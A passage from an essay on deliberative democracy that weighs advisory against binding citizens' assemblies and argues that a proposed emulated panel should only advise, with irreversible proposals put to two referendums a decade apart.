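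Outsiders have the least to accept if a panel's verdict is only advisory. Lafont favours advisory panels partly because minorities could use their findings to challenge settled majority opinion, according to passages from her book in Equality by Lot's *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024). Landemore thinks advisory assemblies are too weak and too easy for politicians to use for show. Experiments support part of her complaint, since a mini-public's gains in legitimacy can vanish or even reverse when politicians ignore its advice. Landemore points to a Michigan commission of 13 ordinary voters that drew binding electoral maps in 2021, though a federal court later ordered new boundaries for some districts around Detroit. Porter, in *Policy by the People*, still wants to see one clearly successful assembly with the final say over a major national issue. An emulated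 panel would be a very risky choice for the first such assembly, because no court could undo its mistakes.

The panel should therefore advise, and its irreversible proposals should go to a referendum with the regional test. Support in British Columbia fell by 18 points in four years, which suggests holding two votes. If the votes were ten years apart, people would have time to study the panel's reasons and find flaws in them. Ten years is short compared with the centuries that living people might need to do the reflecting themselves.
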